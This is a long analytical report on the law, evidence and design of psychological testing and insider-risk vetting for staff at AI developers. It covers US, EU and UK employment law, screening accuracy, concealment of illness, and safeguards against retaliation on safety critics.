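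A test's designed purpose therefore matters more than how the employer plans to use it. The ruling binds courts in only three states, and the law journal MTTLR describes a conflict with another appeals court over the MMPI. An employer that hires nationwide would be safest treating every clinical inventory as a medical test.

Ordinary scales for emotional stability are harder to classify. They may contain items such as "I often feel low for no reason" (an invented example), and the EEOC counts a test as medical if it provides evidence that would lead to identifying a disorder such as depression. This is a problem for an employer choosing on-call responders, because emotional stability is the trait with the clearest laboratory link to performance under pressure. The employer can review the items with a lawyer or give the test only after making a job offer.

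Delaying clinical tests until after a job offer is lawful only if the offer is real, meaning the employer has already evaluated all the non-medical information it could reasonably obtain. Integrity tests and reference checks therefore come before clinical tests. In *Leonel v. American Airlines* (2005), the appeals court that covers California let three applicants with HIV pursue claims against an airline that had taken their blood before finishing its background checks.

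A bad result after a job offer doesn't automatically justify withdrawing the offer. If the employer uses the result to exclude someone because of a disability, on safety grounds, it must show a "direct threat", meaning a significant risk of substantial harm that reasonable adjustments would not remove. A score that hundreds of harmless people share is poor evidence of such a threat. The employer would need to assess the individual, and must keep the medical information in a separate, confidential file.

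### Polygraphs and written honesty tests

Federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs to screen applicants or staff. An employer may ask an employee to take one during an investigation of a specific loss, such as the theft of trade secrets. *Subpart B—Exemptions*, in the eCFR, the continuously updated online version of federal regulations, requires that the employee had access to the property and that the employer reasonably suspects that person. Access alone is not normally enough for reasonable suspicion. The employee must also receive a written explanation at least 48 hours before the test. An AI developer therefore could not test all its engineers once a year to check whether anyone had copied model weights.

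PolicyRisk's *§2006 Exemptions* reproduces a provision that lets private security firms polygraph applicants who would guard nuclear power facilities or proprietary information. A firm that supplies guards to an AI developer might therefore be able to polygraph them, even though the developer could not polygraph its engineers with access to the model weights. The federal government can also polygraph the staff of certain contractors for counterintelligence purposes, but the contractors can't run the tests on its behalf.

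The federal ban does not cover written honesty tests, but not every state's ban exempts them. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 19B* defines a "lie detector" to include any written examination whose results an examiner uses to give a diagnostic opinion about someone's honesty. Employers may not even request such a test, and a company president who allows one can be personally fined or, for a repeat offence, imprisoned for up to 90 days. An overt integrity test seems to fit the definition, a conscientiousness scale probably does not, and an honesty-humility scale is somewhere in between. Job applications must also carry a notice of the ban. In *Massachusetts Employers*, Kokodis and Melnick report a surge of lawsuits since 2023 over missing notices.

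Rhode Island is less strict. The Rhode Island Legislature's *Lie detector tests prohibited* permits written examinations as long as the results are not the primary basis for an employment decision. An employer there would struggle to defend a pass mark that rejects people automatically.

California's rules on automated hiring systems, which took effect in October 2025, matter most to the many AI developers based there. An early draft treated personality questions as medical examinations, but according to *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, 2025), the final version bars such questions before a job offer only if they are likely to elicit information about a disability. Read literally, the definition of an automated system could cover even a fixed questionnaire on a computer. Employers must keep the data for four years, and whether they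 tested the system for bias can count for or against them in court.

### Tests with unequal effects

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers tests that exclude one racial group or sex more than another, even if the employer didn't intend it. Once a plaintiff shows such a disparate impact, the employer must show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less unequal results.

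Personality and integrity tests do well on this point. Sackett and colleagues compared the average scores of Black and White Americans on many hiring methods. The last column below shows how the gaps would affect hiring if an employer used only one method and set the pass mark so that 20 percent of White applicants passed. It assumes that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal spread.

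| Method | White average minus Black average, in standard deviations | Black applicants who would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability test | .79 | 5% |
| Work sample | .67 | 7% |
| Structured interview | .23 | 14% |
| Integrity test | .10 | 17% |
| Conscientiousness | −.07 | 22% |

Under the Uniform Guidelines' rule of thumb, a pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (16 percent here) suggests adverse impact. Black applicants' pass rate is above that threshold on the integrity test but far below it on the cognitive test. Adding an integrity test to a cognitive test narrows the gap less than employers might hope. If scores on the two tests are uncorrelated and weighted equally, the gap on the total is still .63 standard deviations, and only about 7 percent of Black applicants would pass.

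Sex differences can be larger. Ones and Viswesvaran found that, among about 725,000 applicants, women scored .16 of a standard deviation higher than men on overt integrity tests. In a 2008 survey of 55 countries, David Schmitt and colleagues found that women averaged about .40 of a standard deviation lower than men on emotional stability. If an employer set a cutoff that rejected the lowest-scoring tenth of male applicants on that trait, the same cutoff would reject about 19 percent of women. The employer can't fix this by scoring the sexes separately, because Congress banned that in 1991.

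In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules, which prohibit unintended discriminatory effects, as Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. In its view, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. Former EEOC leaders reply that the opinion relies heavily on a justice's solo concurrence and ignores how the Supreme Court has resolved the supposed constitutional conflict, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

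The EEOC planned to finish repealing the interpretive parts of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. But The National Law Review points out that liability comes from Title VII itself, which an agency cannot repeal. Similarly, Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) explains that private plaintiffs can still sue even though the EEOC withdrew its guidance on criminal records in October. An employer that stops collecting validity evidence because the federal government has lost interest may need that evidence in a private lawsuit.

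Enforcement of disability law has not declined in the same way. Littler (2026) counts about 97 substantive lawsuits by the EEOC in the year to September 2026, about 38 percent of which alleged disability discrimination. The ADA is probably the more immediate risk for an employer using psychological tests.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under European data protection law, the first issue is whether the employer needs the information at all. Consent is seldom a valid basis for testing, since an applicant who wants the job can't freely refuse. Most private employers would instead have to show that the test is necessary for a legitimate interest and weigh that interest against the applicant's privacy. A clinical inventory is also likely to produce health data, which needs a further legal ground. A test with a validity of .10 would be hard to defend as necessary under these rules.

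Applicants in the EU also have a right, with limited exceptions, not to face significant decisions that a machine makes alone. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if someone else relies on it heavily. An employer may therefore still break the rule if a manager approves whatever the software recommends. Britain relaxed its version of the rule in February 2026 and now allows most automated decisions with safeguards, such as a chance to contest the result, but it keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health information. British employers also generally may not ask about health before making an offer, except in national security vetting.

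The EU's AI Act classes the use of AI to evaluate candidates as high-risk and adds duties, including human oversight, record-keeping and telling applicants that the employer is using such a system. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The official text on EUR-Lex attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national regulators. A questionnaire that adds up answers with a fixed key would probably not count as AI, but a language model that scores interviews would.

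The Act's outright bans have applied since February 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that the amendment did not suspend them. One forbids AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so software that rates how nervous a candidate looks on video is a poor choice. Another forbids AI that uses only a profile or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. This ban is aimed mainly at policing, and it is unclear how far it restricts private employers. A vendor offering to predict theft of trade secrets from a personality profile should still have to explain why the ban doesn't apply.

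### Why a nuclear operator has more room

A US nuclear operator can answer many of these objections by pointing to the federal access rule. The ADA's regulations give an employer a defence when another federal law requires its action, so the operator doesn't have to prove afresh that psychological assessment is necessary. In Europe, a legal obligation is likewise a separate ground for processing personal data. The ADA defence covers only what the law requires, so an operator that chose to add a second inventory would be in much the same position as any other company.

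An AI developer has to make its own case for testing staff in each role. It could argue that the theft of model weights would be as harmful as sabotage at a power plant, but no regulator has ruled on that question, decided which staff should be tested or given rejected workers a right to a review. A statute on AI security could change this, but until then a developer that copies the nuclear programme takes on the same duties without the same legal protection.

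### Autistic applicants and people with treated illness

Some people get worrying scores because of a condition that doesn't affect whether they can be trusted. Jennifer Lodi-Smith and colleagues found in a 2019 review that autistic characteristics were associated with lower scores on all of the Big Five traits, particularly extraversion and emotional stability. If autistic applicants scored three-quarters of a standard deviation below others on a scale, a cutoff that rejected 10 percent of other applicants would reject about 30 percent of autistic applicants.

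The damage to an AI developer could be considerable, since autistic traits are somewhat more common among scientists and mathematicians than in other fields. Autistic staff may also be good at some of the most important work. Lorne Hartman and colleagues (2023) asked 33 autistic and 34 other employees how they would react to problems at work. The autistic group were more likely to say that they would speak up, and their answers depended less on how many other people had noticed the problem. The sample was very small and the situations were hypothetical, but a company that used a sociability scale to choose its evaluators might turn away the people most willing to report a bad result.

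The format of a test can exclude people too. In *Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017), a British applicant with Asperger's syndrome asked to give short written answers instead of taking a multiple-choice test of judgement. The employer refused, and she narrowly failed the test. An appeal tribunal accepted that the employer was entitled to test her decision-making, but upheld the finding that it had discriminated by insisting on the multiple-choice format.

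People with treated mental illness face a similar problem. In 2012 a Kroger supermarket turned down Kyle Behm, a student who had been treated for bipolar disorder, after an online personality test. He noticed that the questions resembled those in an assessment he had taken in hospital. His father filed complaints against seven companies, and one of them, Lowe's, later agreed to change its application process. The case does not prove that the illness caused the low score. But employers concerned with safety need to distinguish people whose illness is under control from people who need help now, and a questionnaire about moods can't easily do that.

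### Pilots who hide symptoms

The best evidence that screening can lead staff to hide illness comes from aviation. Pilots must pass regular medical examinations and report their diagnoses, and they can't fly if they lose their medical certificate. William Hoffman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,765 American pilots. About 56 percent said they had avoided health care in some way for fear of losing their certificate, and about 27 percent had withheld or misrepresented information on a medical questionnaire. Pilots with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the true figures could be lower.

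Official records also show concealment. In 2023 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was investigating about 4,800 pilots suspected of drawing veterans' disability benefits for conditions they had not declared to the agency. By August it had closed about half the cases and ordered about 60 pilots to stop flying, which suggests many of the others had hidden conditions they could have declared without being grounded.

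People answer differently when they are anonymous. Alexander Wu and colleagues (2016) gave airline pilots a depression questionnaire in an anonymous online survey. Of the 1,848 who completed it, 12.6 percent met the threshold for depression, and about 4 percent reported recent suicidal thoughts. Few of these pilots would be likely to disclose such symptoms to an examiner who could ground them.

A strict rule can make a workforce less safe, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 staff become depressed, and that an untreated person has a 4 percent chance of a serious error while a treated one has a 2 percent chance. With no rule, 60 seek treatment and the group makes 2.8 serious errors on average. Now suppose the employer removes anyone who seeks treatment. If 25 still seek it and 75 hide their illness, those 75 make 3.0 serious errors on average, more than the whole group made without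 the rule. In this example, the rule increases serious errors if more than 70 of the 100 hide their illness. Nobody has measured the real figures well enough to say whether such a rule would increase or reduce serious errors among pilots.

Fear of a rule may persist after the rule is relaxed. In 2010 the FAA began to let pilots whose condition was stable fly while taking any of four common antidepressants. It also gave pilots who had hidden their treatment six months to disclose it without civil penalties. Hoffman's survey still found widespread avoidance more than a decade later.

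People may also fear a rule that doesn't apply to them. The National Research Council found that laboratory scientists were worried about a ban on anyone whom a court had declared mentally incompetent or committed to an institution. The ban did not cover depression, bipolar disorder or voluntary treatment, even in hospital, and the committee urged the government to say so clearly. The agency that handles most US security clearances has tried publishing its record. It made 5.4 million decisions between 2012 and 2020 and denied or revoked 62 clearances for psychological concerns alone.

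An AI developer doesn't license its engineers, but it could create the same incentive to conceal illness by making access to model weights depend on a clinical test. An engineer who expects to lose an interesting job after admitting to insomnia or panic attacks has a good reason to hide them, and a responder who hides them may be on call during the next emergency.

### How applicants react

Neil Anderson and colleagues (2010) combined studies from 17 countries and found that applicants preferred interviews and work samples. Personality tests came in the middle, and honesty tests near the bottom, not far above handwriting analysis. John Hausknecht and colleagues (2004) reviewed 86 samples with 48,750 people and found that those who thought a selection process was fair viewed the employer more favourably and were more inclined to accept an offer. But most of this research measures attitudes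 and intentions. Julie McCarthy and colleagues (2013) also measured job performance, and found some evidence that candidates' reactions were related to it indirectly, through their test scores. The reactions did not affect how well the tests predicted performance.

Intrusive questions can also lead to lawsuits. Target gave applicants for jobs as store guards a 704-item test that asked about religious belief and sexual attraction. In 1991 a California appeals court found that the questions violated the applicants' privacy, which the state's constitution protects against private companies as well as the government. Target settled for more than $1 million while the state's supreme court was reviewing the case, so the ruling is not a precedent.

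For an AI developer, the reactions of a few scarce specialists may matter more than the average applicant's. The National Research Council noted that a rejected scientist often remains in the same small research community, and the same is true of people who test AI models. An evaluator rejected by one company after a questionnaire may later work for a competitor, an outside auditor or a regulator, and will probably tell friends who are considering applying about it.

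### When the possible harm is very large

The best argument for accepting these harms is that a catastrophe would be far worse. A rejected engineer loses one job and can usually find another, whereas the theft of a dangerous model's weights could harm many people who had no say. Society already accepts this reasoning for nuclear weapons work, where it excludes some trustworthy people to reduce a tiny risk. If an AI model were comparably dangerous, it would be strange to be more lenient with the people who guard it.

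The argument is sound but incomplete, because the case for a test depends on how much harm it prevents as well as how much harm is possible. Suppose a pass mark turns away about 250 harmless applicants for each future thief it stops. If the company's other controls would have foiled 95 percent of those thieves anyway, the test wrongly rejects about 5,000 applicants for each successful theft it prevents. Better access controls therefore weaken the case for the test even when the possible harm stays the same. Concealment weakens it further, because a clinical screen could increase the risk it was meant to reduce if more people hide their illness and go untreated.

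Very high stakes justify sacrifices by an employer more readily than sacrifices it imposes on applicants. A company that considers its models dangerous enough to justify rejecting hundreds of innocent applicants should first be willing to slow down transfers, pay for a second engineer on each shift and keep staff on full pay while they recover from illness. If it still wants to exclude an applicant, it can limit the harm by offering them a different job without access to the weights.

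## Putting together and testing a vetting programme at an AI developer

Suppose that an AI developer employs 5,000 people, 300 of them in critical roles: 80 engineers with access to model weights, 90 on-call responders, 110 evaluators and 20 executives. Each year it fills 60 of these posts and considers five finalists for each. The figures are invented, but they allow estimates of what a vetting programme would cost, what it might achieve and how long the company would need to find out whether it works.

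### Limiting what one person can do

The company should begin with safeguards that do not depend on anyone's character, because these also work against people who would pass every test. The simplest is often to reduce the number of people with access. If one engineer in 1,000 would steal the weights, there is about an 8 percent chance that a group of 80 includes at least one thief. Rejecting the lowest-scoring tenth of applicants on a test with a validity of .30, which is generous for theft, would lower that chance to about 5 percent. Limiting access to 20 of the 80 engineers, without rejecting any applicants, would lower it to about 2 percent.

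OpenAI seems to have had room for such cuts in access. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports, citing people familiar with the company, that anyone with access to its code could see technical details of many projects. In August 2026 an executive reportedly moved a quarter of the production engineers to work on security infrastructure, which gives some idea of how much staff time it takes to tighten access late.

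A stronger safeguard is to make the weights slow to copy out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, proposes keeping weights in isolated systems whose outgoing links have a physical speed limit. Copying 2 terabytes of weights over a link that carries 100 kilobytes a second would take about 230 days. The draft also requires two people to authorise critical operations and two to be present in the most sensitive areas.

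Logs should cover staff's prompts to internal models and the models' responses, as well as access to files. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that an ordinary log records who opened a stored document, whereas an unreleased model can generate sensitive information on demand. This logging is intrusive, so staff should know what the company records, why, and who can read it.

### Comparing three options for hiring

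With those safeguards in place, the company can choose between three ways of hiring. It could rely on ordinary interviews and background checks, with no psychological testing. It could switch to structured interviews and add a drill or work sample. Or it could take the second approach and also give finalists a conscientiousness inventory.

The table assumes that ordinary interviews correlate with job performance at .20. For structured interviews and work samples, it uses the averages of .42 and .33 found by Sackett and colleagues, and assumes a correlation of .30 between the two methods. For the inventory, which asks about behaviour at work, it reduces the average of .25 by a third, to .17, to allow for faking, and assumes a correlation of .10 with each of the other two methods. The company hires the best of the five finalists for each post.

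| | No psychological testing | Structured interviews and drills | Interviews, drills and inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with job performance | .20 | .47 | .48 |
| Chance that an above-average scorer performs above average | 56% | 66% | 66% |
| Average hire's advantage over the average finalist, in standard deviations | .23 | .55 | .56 |
| Extra staff time a year | None | 3,600 hours | 3,600 hours, plus scoring and legal review |

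Across 60 hires, structured interviews and drills improve total performance by as much as raising 19 people's performance by one standard deviation. Adding the inventory is equivalent to raising about one more person's performance by the same amount.

At 12 hours of staff time for each of 300 finalists, the interviews and drills would take 3,600 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) reports that most insider-risk posts at AI companies pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. At those rates, the interviews and drills would cost between $400,000 and $1 million. The inventory would cost $30,000 at $100 a test, though fees for a lawyer and a psychologist could easily double or triple that.

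All these correlations are for overall performance, and safe conduct might be easier or harder to predict. A rough estimate suggests that the inventory would be no more useful for predicting misconduct. Suppose that 3 of the 60 people the company would otherwise hire each year would commit serious misconduct, and that the inventory predicts misconduct with a correlation of .15. The 6 lowest scorers each year would then include a future offender about once every two years. If further investigation of the low scorers identified half of the future offenders among them, the company would avoid one bad hire every four years. If it also wrongly implicated 5 percent of the harmless low scorers, the company would lose a good hire about as often.

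Interviews and drills are therefore the better choice. They also resemble the job, which makes them easier to defend to applicants and in court. The inventory is worth a trial at most, and the engineers are the best group for it. They have to follow the approved transfer route, a routine task that conscientiousness ought to help with, and the company can check its logs to see whether it does.

### A programme for the four roles

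| Role | Before access | After access |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer with access to weights | Structured interview about past shortcuts; work sample with a slow approval step; conscientiousness scale, on trial only | Two-person approval; mock requests from a false "manager" |
| On-call responder | Three short incident drills; structured interview | New drills twice a year; limits on shift length |
| Evaluator | Exercise with a planted fault and a hopeful manager; interview about an unwelcome finding | Comparison of drafts with final reports; direct route to the board |
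| Executive | Interview about past decisions, run by an adviser whom the board appoints | Written release conditions; outside log of exceptions |

Neither evaluators nor responders take a personality inventory. For evaluators, a scale that rewards agreeableness could screen out the people who raise objections. For responders, drills are closer to the job than an inventory is, and questions about emotional stability may count as medical questions.

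The order of the vetting steps affects cost and fairness. The company runs the interview and exercise first, then asks former colleagues specific questions about the preferred candidate's conduct. It checks identity and employment history last, because those checks are the most intrusive and it needs them for only one person per post. The new employee starts with limited access and gets more as the company completes its checks.

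The identity check has become more important. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company warns that job seekers using false identities have targeted it and that it expects more of them. An impostor can give ideal answers to any questionnaire, so someone should meet the candidate in person, compare them with their documents and confirm that they are the person who appeared in the video interviews.

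An outside psychologist keeps the inventory scores, and neither the hiring panel nor any manager sees them. If the scale passes its trial, a score in the lowest tenth may lead to one more structured interview and nothing else. The interviewer asks about relevant conduct, such as how the applicant has dealt with tedious security rules. With 80 finalists a year for engineering posts, eight people would get this interview because of their scores. The psychologist should add eight others at random and not tell the interviewer which applicants were added, so that an invitation doesn't count against anyone. The panel then bases its decision on what it learned in the interview.

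A rejected candidate, or an employee who loses access, can ask for the reasons, correct mistakes and explain the circumstances. The National Research Council recommended widening appeals in this way for laboratory scientists, who until then could challenge only factual errors. It favoured considering how long ago something happened and how the person has behaved since. At the developer, a panel of three could hear appeals within 30 days. Staff would elect one member, and the chair would come from outside the company. Employees would do other work at full pay in the meantime.

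### A trial that the inventory can fail

The trial is a validation study in which the psychologist locks away the scores of the first group of engineers. The company tells applicants truthfully that the scores will not count. It decides in advance to compare the scores with departures from the approved route over the first 18 months.

The company hires only about 16 such engineers a year, far too few for a useful result. Five developers of the same size would together hire 80 a year and reach 200 engineers in two and a half years. With the follow-up period, the trial would take four years. The developers would need to use the same inventory and the same rules for counting departures from procedure, so that none of them excuses as an "urgent exception" something the others count as a breach.

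The developers jointly pay an outside analyst who has no stake in the test and may publish whatever the result. Each company sends the analyst scores and outcomes, with code numbers in place of names. The analyst calculates the correlation between scores and outcomes within each company, then combines the correlations. If the data were pooled first, a company whose applicants scored low and whose very slow transfer system led many staff to leave could make the test seem to work even if it predicted nothing inside any company.

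AI developers may hesitate to share records of their own staff's breaches with rivals. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes trusted channels through which developers could exchange reports of incidents and near misses. The experts consulted for the paper ranked this second in importance among the priorities they considered. Such a channel could also carry the trial's data, although employees' test scores would need stricter privacy rules than most incident reports do.

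The developers should also agree beforehand on what result would make them drop the test. One possible rule is to drop it unless its scores correlate with safe conduct at .10 or more among the 200 engineers, after allowing for interview and work-sample results. Under this rule, a worthless test would be kept about 8 percent of the time, and a test with a true correlation of .20 about 92 percent of the time. Removal should be the default because a company that has paid for a test will usually find a reason to wait for more data.

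The developers could reject the test if its scores don't correlate with performance in this first group, since these applicants have little reason to fake their answers and the test is unlikely to do better when a job depends on it. If the scores do correlate, the developers would still need a second group, in which low scorers get an extra interview, to see whether the correlation holds once applicants know the score has consequences.

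### Observation and reporting after hiring

The National Research Council committee put more faith in measures taken after hiring. Its report on pathogen laboratories recommended engaged managers, staff trained to recognise warning signs, and ways for people to report concerns about themselves or others. If most insiders show signs before they act, as the committee believed, colleagues may have months to notice something that no hiring test could have picked up.

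AI developers already do some of this training. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes an exercise in which a spy with a child befriends an OpenAI employee at a playground and keeps asking about work. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

The case of the OpenAI engineer arrested in October shows how ambiguous such signs can be. According to NDTV, a member of the Saudi royal family kept in touch with him and tried to hire him for an AI start-up in Saudi Arabia, and a court filing alleges that he used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to the country. His lawyer called the allegations out of character and noted that prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. AI companies constantly recruit one another's staff, so a job approach alone means very little.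 A company could ask staff to report approaches from foreign officials or investors and promise that reporting one will not harm them, which would make an unreported approach more informative than it is now.

Managers need help with this. The committee observed that laboratory managers usually earn promotion through their research and may never have learned to manage people, which is probably also true of many AI team leaders. The committee saw an advantage in employee assistance programmes, which offer confidential counselling and referrals, because a manager only has to notice that someone's work has declined and suggest the programme, without diagnosing the cause.

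People report concerns when they trust the reporting system. The committee cites a review that found the most effective systems are simple, easy to reach, able to get the facts right, quick to respond and free of punishment for the person who reports. The American pilots' union comes close to this with a committee of trained volunteers, to whom a pilot can report that a colleague seems too stressed to fly. The volunteers keep no written records, work independently of management and can refer the colleague to a mental health professional. An AI developer could set up something similar for responders, with a separate channel for suspected crimes, which could not be kept confidential in this way.

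The evidence that these programmes prevent harm is much weaker than the argument for them. The committee did not review monitoring programmes in detail. Harmless people can also show the same signs as insiders. If 5 percent of the harmless staff in a group of 300 show a worrying sign each year, colleagues will raise about 15 false alarms a year. That is tolerable if the usual response is a conversation and an offer of help, but not if it is suspension. The committee also thought that reporting requirements imposed after an incident could backfire unless staff saw them as part of a positive change.

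A developer can at least measure whether the system is working by tracking how often staff use each channel and how quickly someone responds, and by asking those who reported a problem whether they would do so again. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends regular surveys of how security measures affect people's work, along with counselling and ethics advisers for staff under the most pressure. A fall in reports might mean that there are fewer problems or that people have become afraid to mention them, and an anonymous survey could help show which.

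### When testing makes people less careful

If managers trust the screening and relax other safeguards even slightly, the loss can outweigh the test's benefit. Suppose that access controls stop 95 percent of attempted thefts, so that five of 100 would-be thieves would succeed. A test that turned away a quarter of them would leave 75, of whom about four would succeed if the controls stayed the same. If colleagues grew more trusting and the controls stopped only 90 percent of attempts, seven or eight would succeed. The test's benefit disappears once the controls stop only about 93 percent.

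Few companies would notice such a drop by watching for real thefts, but they can detect it with mock requests. Before the inventory trial starts, the developer's security team could send engineers 200 improper requests to approve a transfer, record how many they refuse, and repeat this every six months. With 200 requests each time, a fall in the refusal rate from 95 to 85 percent would be very unlikely to happen by chance, but a fall to 93 percent could. The company should also forbid anyone to cite a colleague's vetting to justify skipping a check. Nobody who approves transfers should know whether the person asking took the inventory.

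### Vetting as a weapon against critics

The employees who complain most about a company may be the ones protecting it. According to NDTV, OpenAI employees spent years warning leaders and the board about weak security, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. A vetting programme could easily have recorded these employees as disgruntled.

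Standard security advice could lead a developer to treat staff who object to a release as possible insider threats. The American security guidance that Thiergart and colleagues adopt recommends using personnel records to look for insiders, because "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior and conflicts with coworkers" have preceded some insider crimes. An evaluator who spends three months trying to stop a release will produce such a pattern. The guidance acknowledges the privacy problem and calls for lawyers to take part, but a company's lawyers work for its management.

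A developer can write a narrower list of warning signs, which should exclude safety complaints, refusals to approve a release, and authorised contact with regulators or outside evaluators. The developer should also require an outside reviewer's consent before anyone reassesses an employee who has raised a safety concern in the past year. In an emergency, the reassessment could begin without that consent, and the reviewer could decide within a few days. A spy could exploit this protection by filing a complaint, so it should delay only the reassessment and leave ordinary access controls and logging in force.

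The board should then compare the staff who lose access with those who have raised formal safety concerns. Suppose that 30 of the 300 staff have raised concerns and that 10 people lose access in a year. If the two were unrelated, an average of one of those 10 would have raised concerns. Four or more would have done so in only about one year in 90, but two or more would have done so in about one year in four, so mild retaliation could go undetected for years. The comparison works best alongside individual appeals.

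The reviewer should report to the board's independent members and have a fixed term and a budget that managers cannot cut, because no rule helps much if executives control the reviewer. If staff still distrust the system, the company should drop the inventory, whatever the trial finds. An evaluator who keeps quiet about a problem for fear of what might go in their file could do more damage than any hire the inventory would have prevented.

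### Proposals for clearance-style vetting

Published proposals for AI developers mostly go further than this programme in investigating people's lives, but rely less on personality tests. Thiergart and colleagues propose sorting every job into one of five tiers according to its access. All staff would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and the company would also interview staff in the top two tiers and their referees. It would repeat its checks every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. Staff in higher tiers would also report foreign contacts and give notice of travel. The draft specifies no personality test, though it leaves the detailed vetting procedures to a companion document.

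Its developers doubt that this would be enough against a determined state, because a private company cannot investigate people as a government can. Gekker and colleagues therefore propose adapting government clearances for staff with sensitive access. Clearance investigations cover finances, foreign contacts, drug use, social media and patterns of mental health treatment, and can include a polygraph. The paper cites the Google engineer accused in 2024 of taking trade secrets, who has since been convicted. Its experts ranked the idea tenth for cost-effectiveness but did not place it in their top ten for importance.

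Gekker and colleagues themselves warn that overly strict vetting can slow research, make the work depend too much on a few cleared people and put off talented applicants. They also accept that some elements of clearance may not suit unclassified private work. Mental health questions could reasonably be left out, since pilots' experience suggests that they would lead some staff to avoid treatment. Financial questions are easier to justify for the few people who could sell the weights, provided that the developer responds to debt by offering help.

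A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and it listed help with vetting staff as one form of support, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive intelligence and give the company only a recommendation about access. This would reduce the conflict with a California law that lets applicants request a copy of some background reports. But an applicant cannot answer evidence that neither they nor the employer has seen, so the appeal would be almost meaningless. Letting an outside reviewer with security clearance examine the evidence would partly address this problem.

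Just Security also argues against excluding staff by nationality, citing an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Under existing rules for defence exports, employers can instead examine a person's own conduct, such as regular travel to certain countries or continuing business ties there. Judging conduct is fairer and probably more informative, though having relatives abroad can still make an innocent person look risky.

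Some proposals concern personality, especially that of leaders. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that people with extreme narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits could do lasting harm if they held great power, for example as heads of major companies. They propose developing tests that such people cannot manipulate, and others have suggested using such tests on AI developers' staff. IMD's *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn't be made by "dark personalities"* (2023) makes a similar case about narcissism and overconfidence in the leaders of AI companies.

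It is reasonable to want to test executives too, since companies usually screen only junior staff. Huxiu reports that corporate security teams have no veto over executives. But no test is yet impossible to fake, and measures that are harder to fake tend to be noisier. A dishonest executive would be among the people most able to beat a questionnaire, and a board could stop asking questions after seeing a good score. Limits on what an executive can approve alone would protect the company without requiring it to judge the executive's character.

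A developer could also feed psychological scores and personnel records into the software that monitors staff computers, so that it watches some people more closely. This could make a worthless test look accurate. Suppose that 10 percent of both high and low scorers break a rule each year, and that the software catches 80 percent of breaches by low scorers, whom it watches closely, but only 40 percent of those by high scorers. The software will record breaches by 8 percent of low scorers and 4 percent of high scorers, so a low score will appear to double the risk. To learn whether the scores predict rule-breaking, the developer has to monitor everyone in the same role equally.
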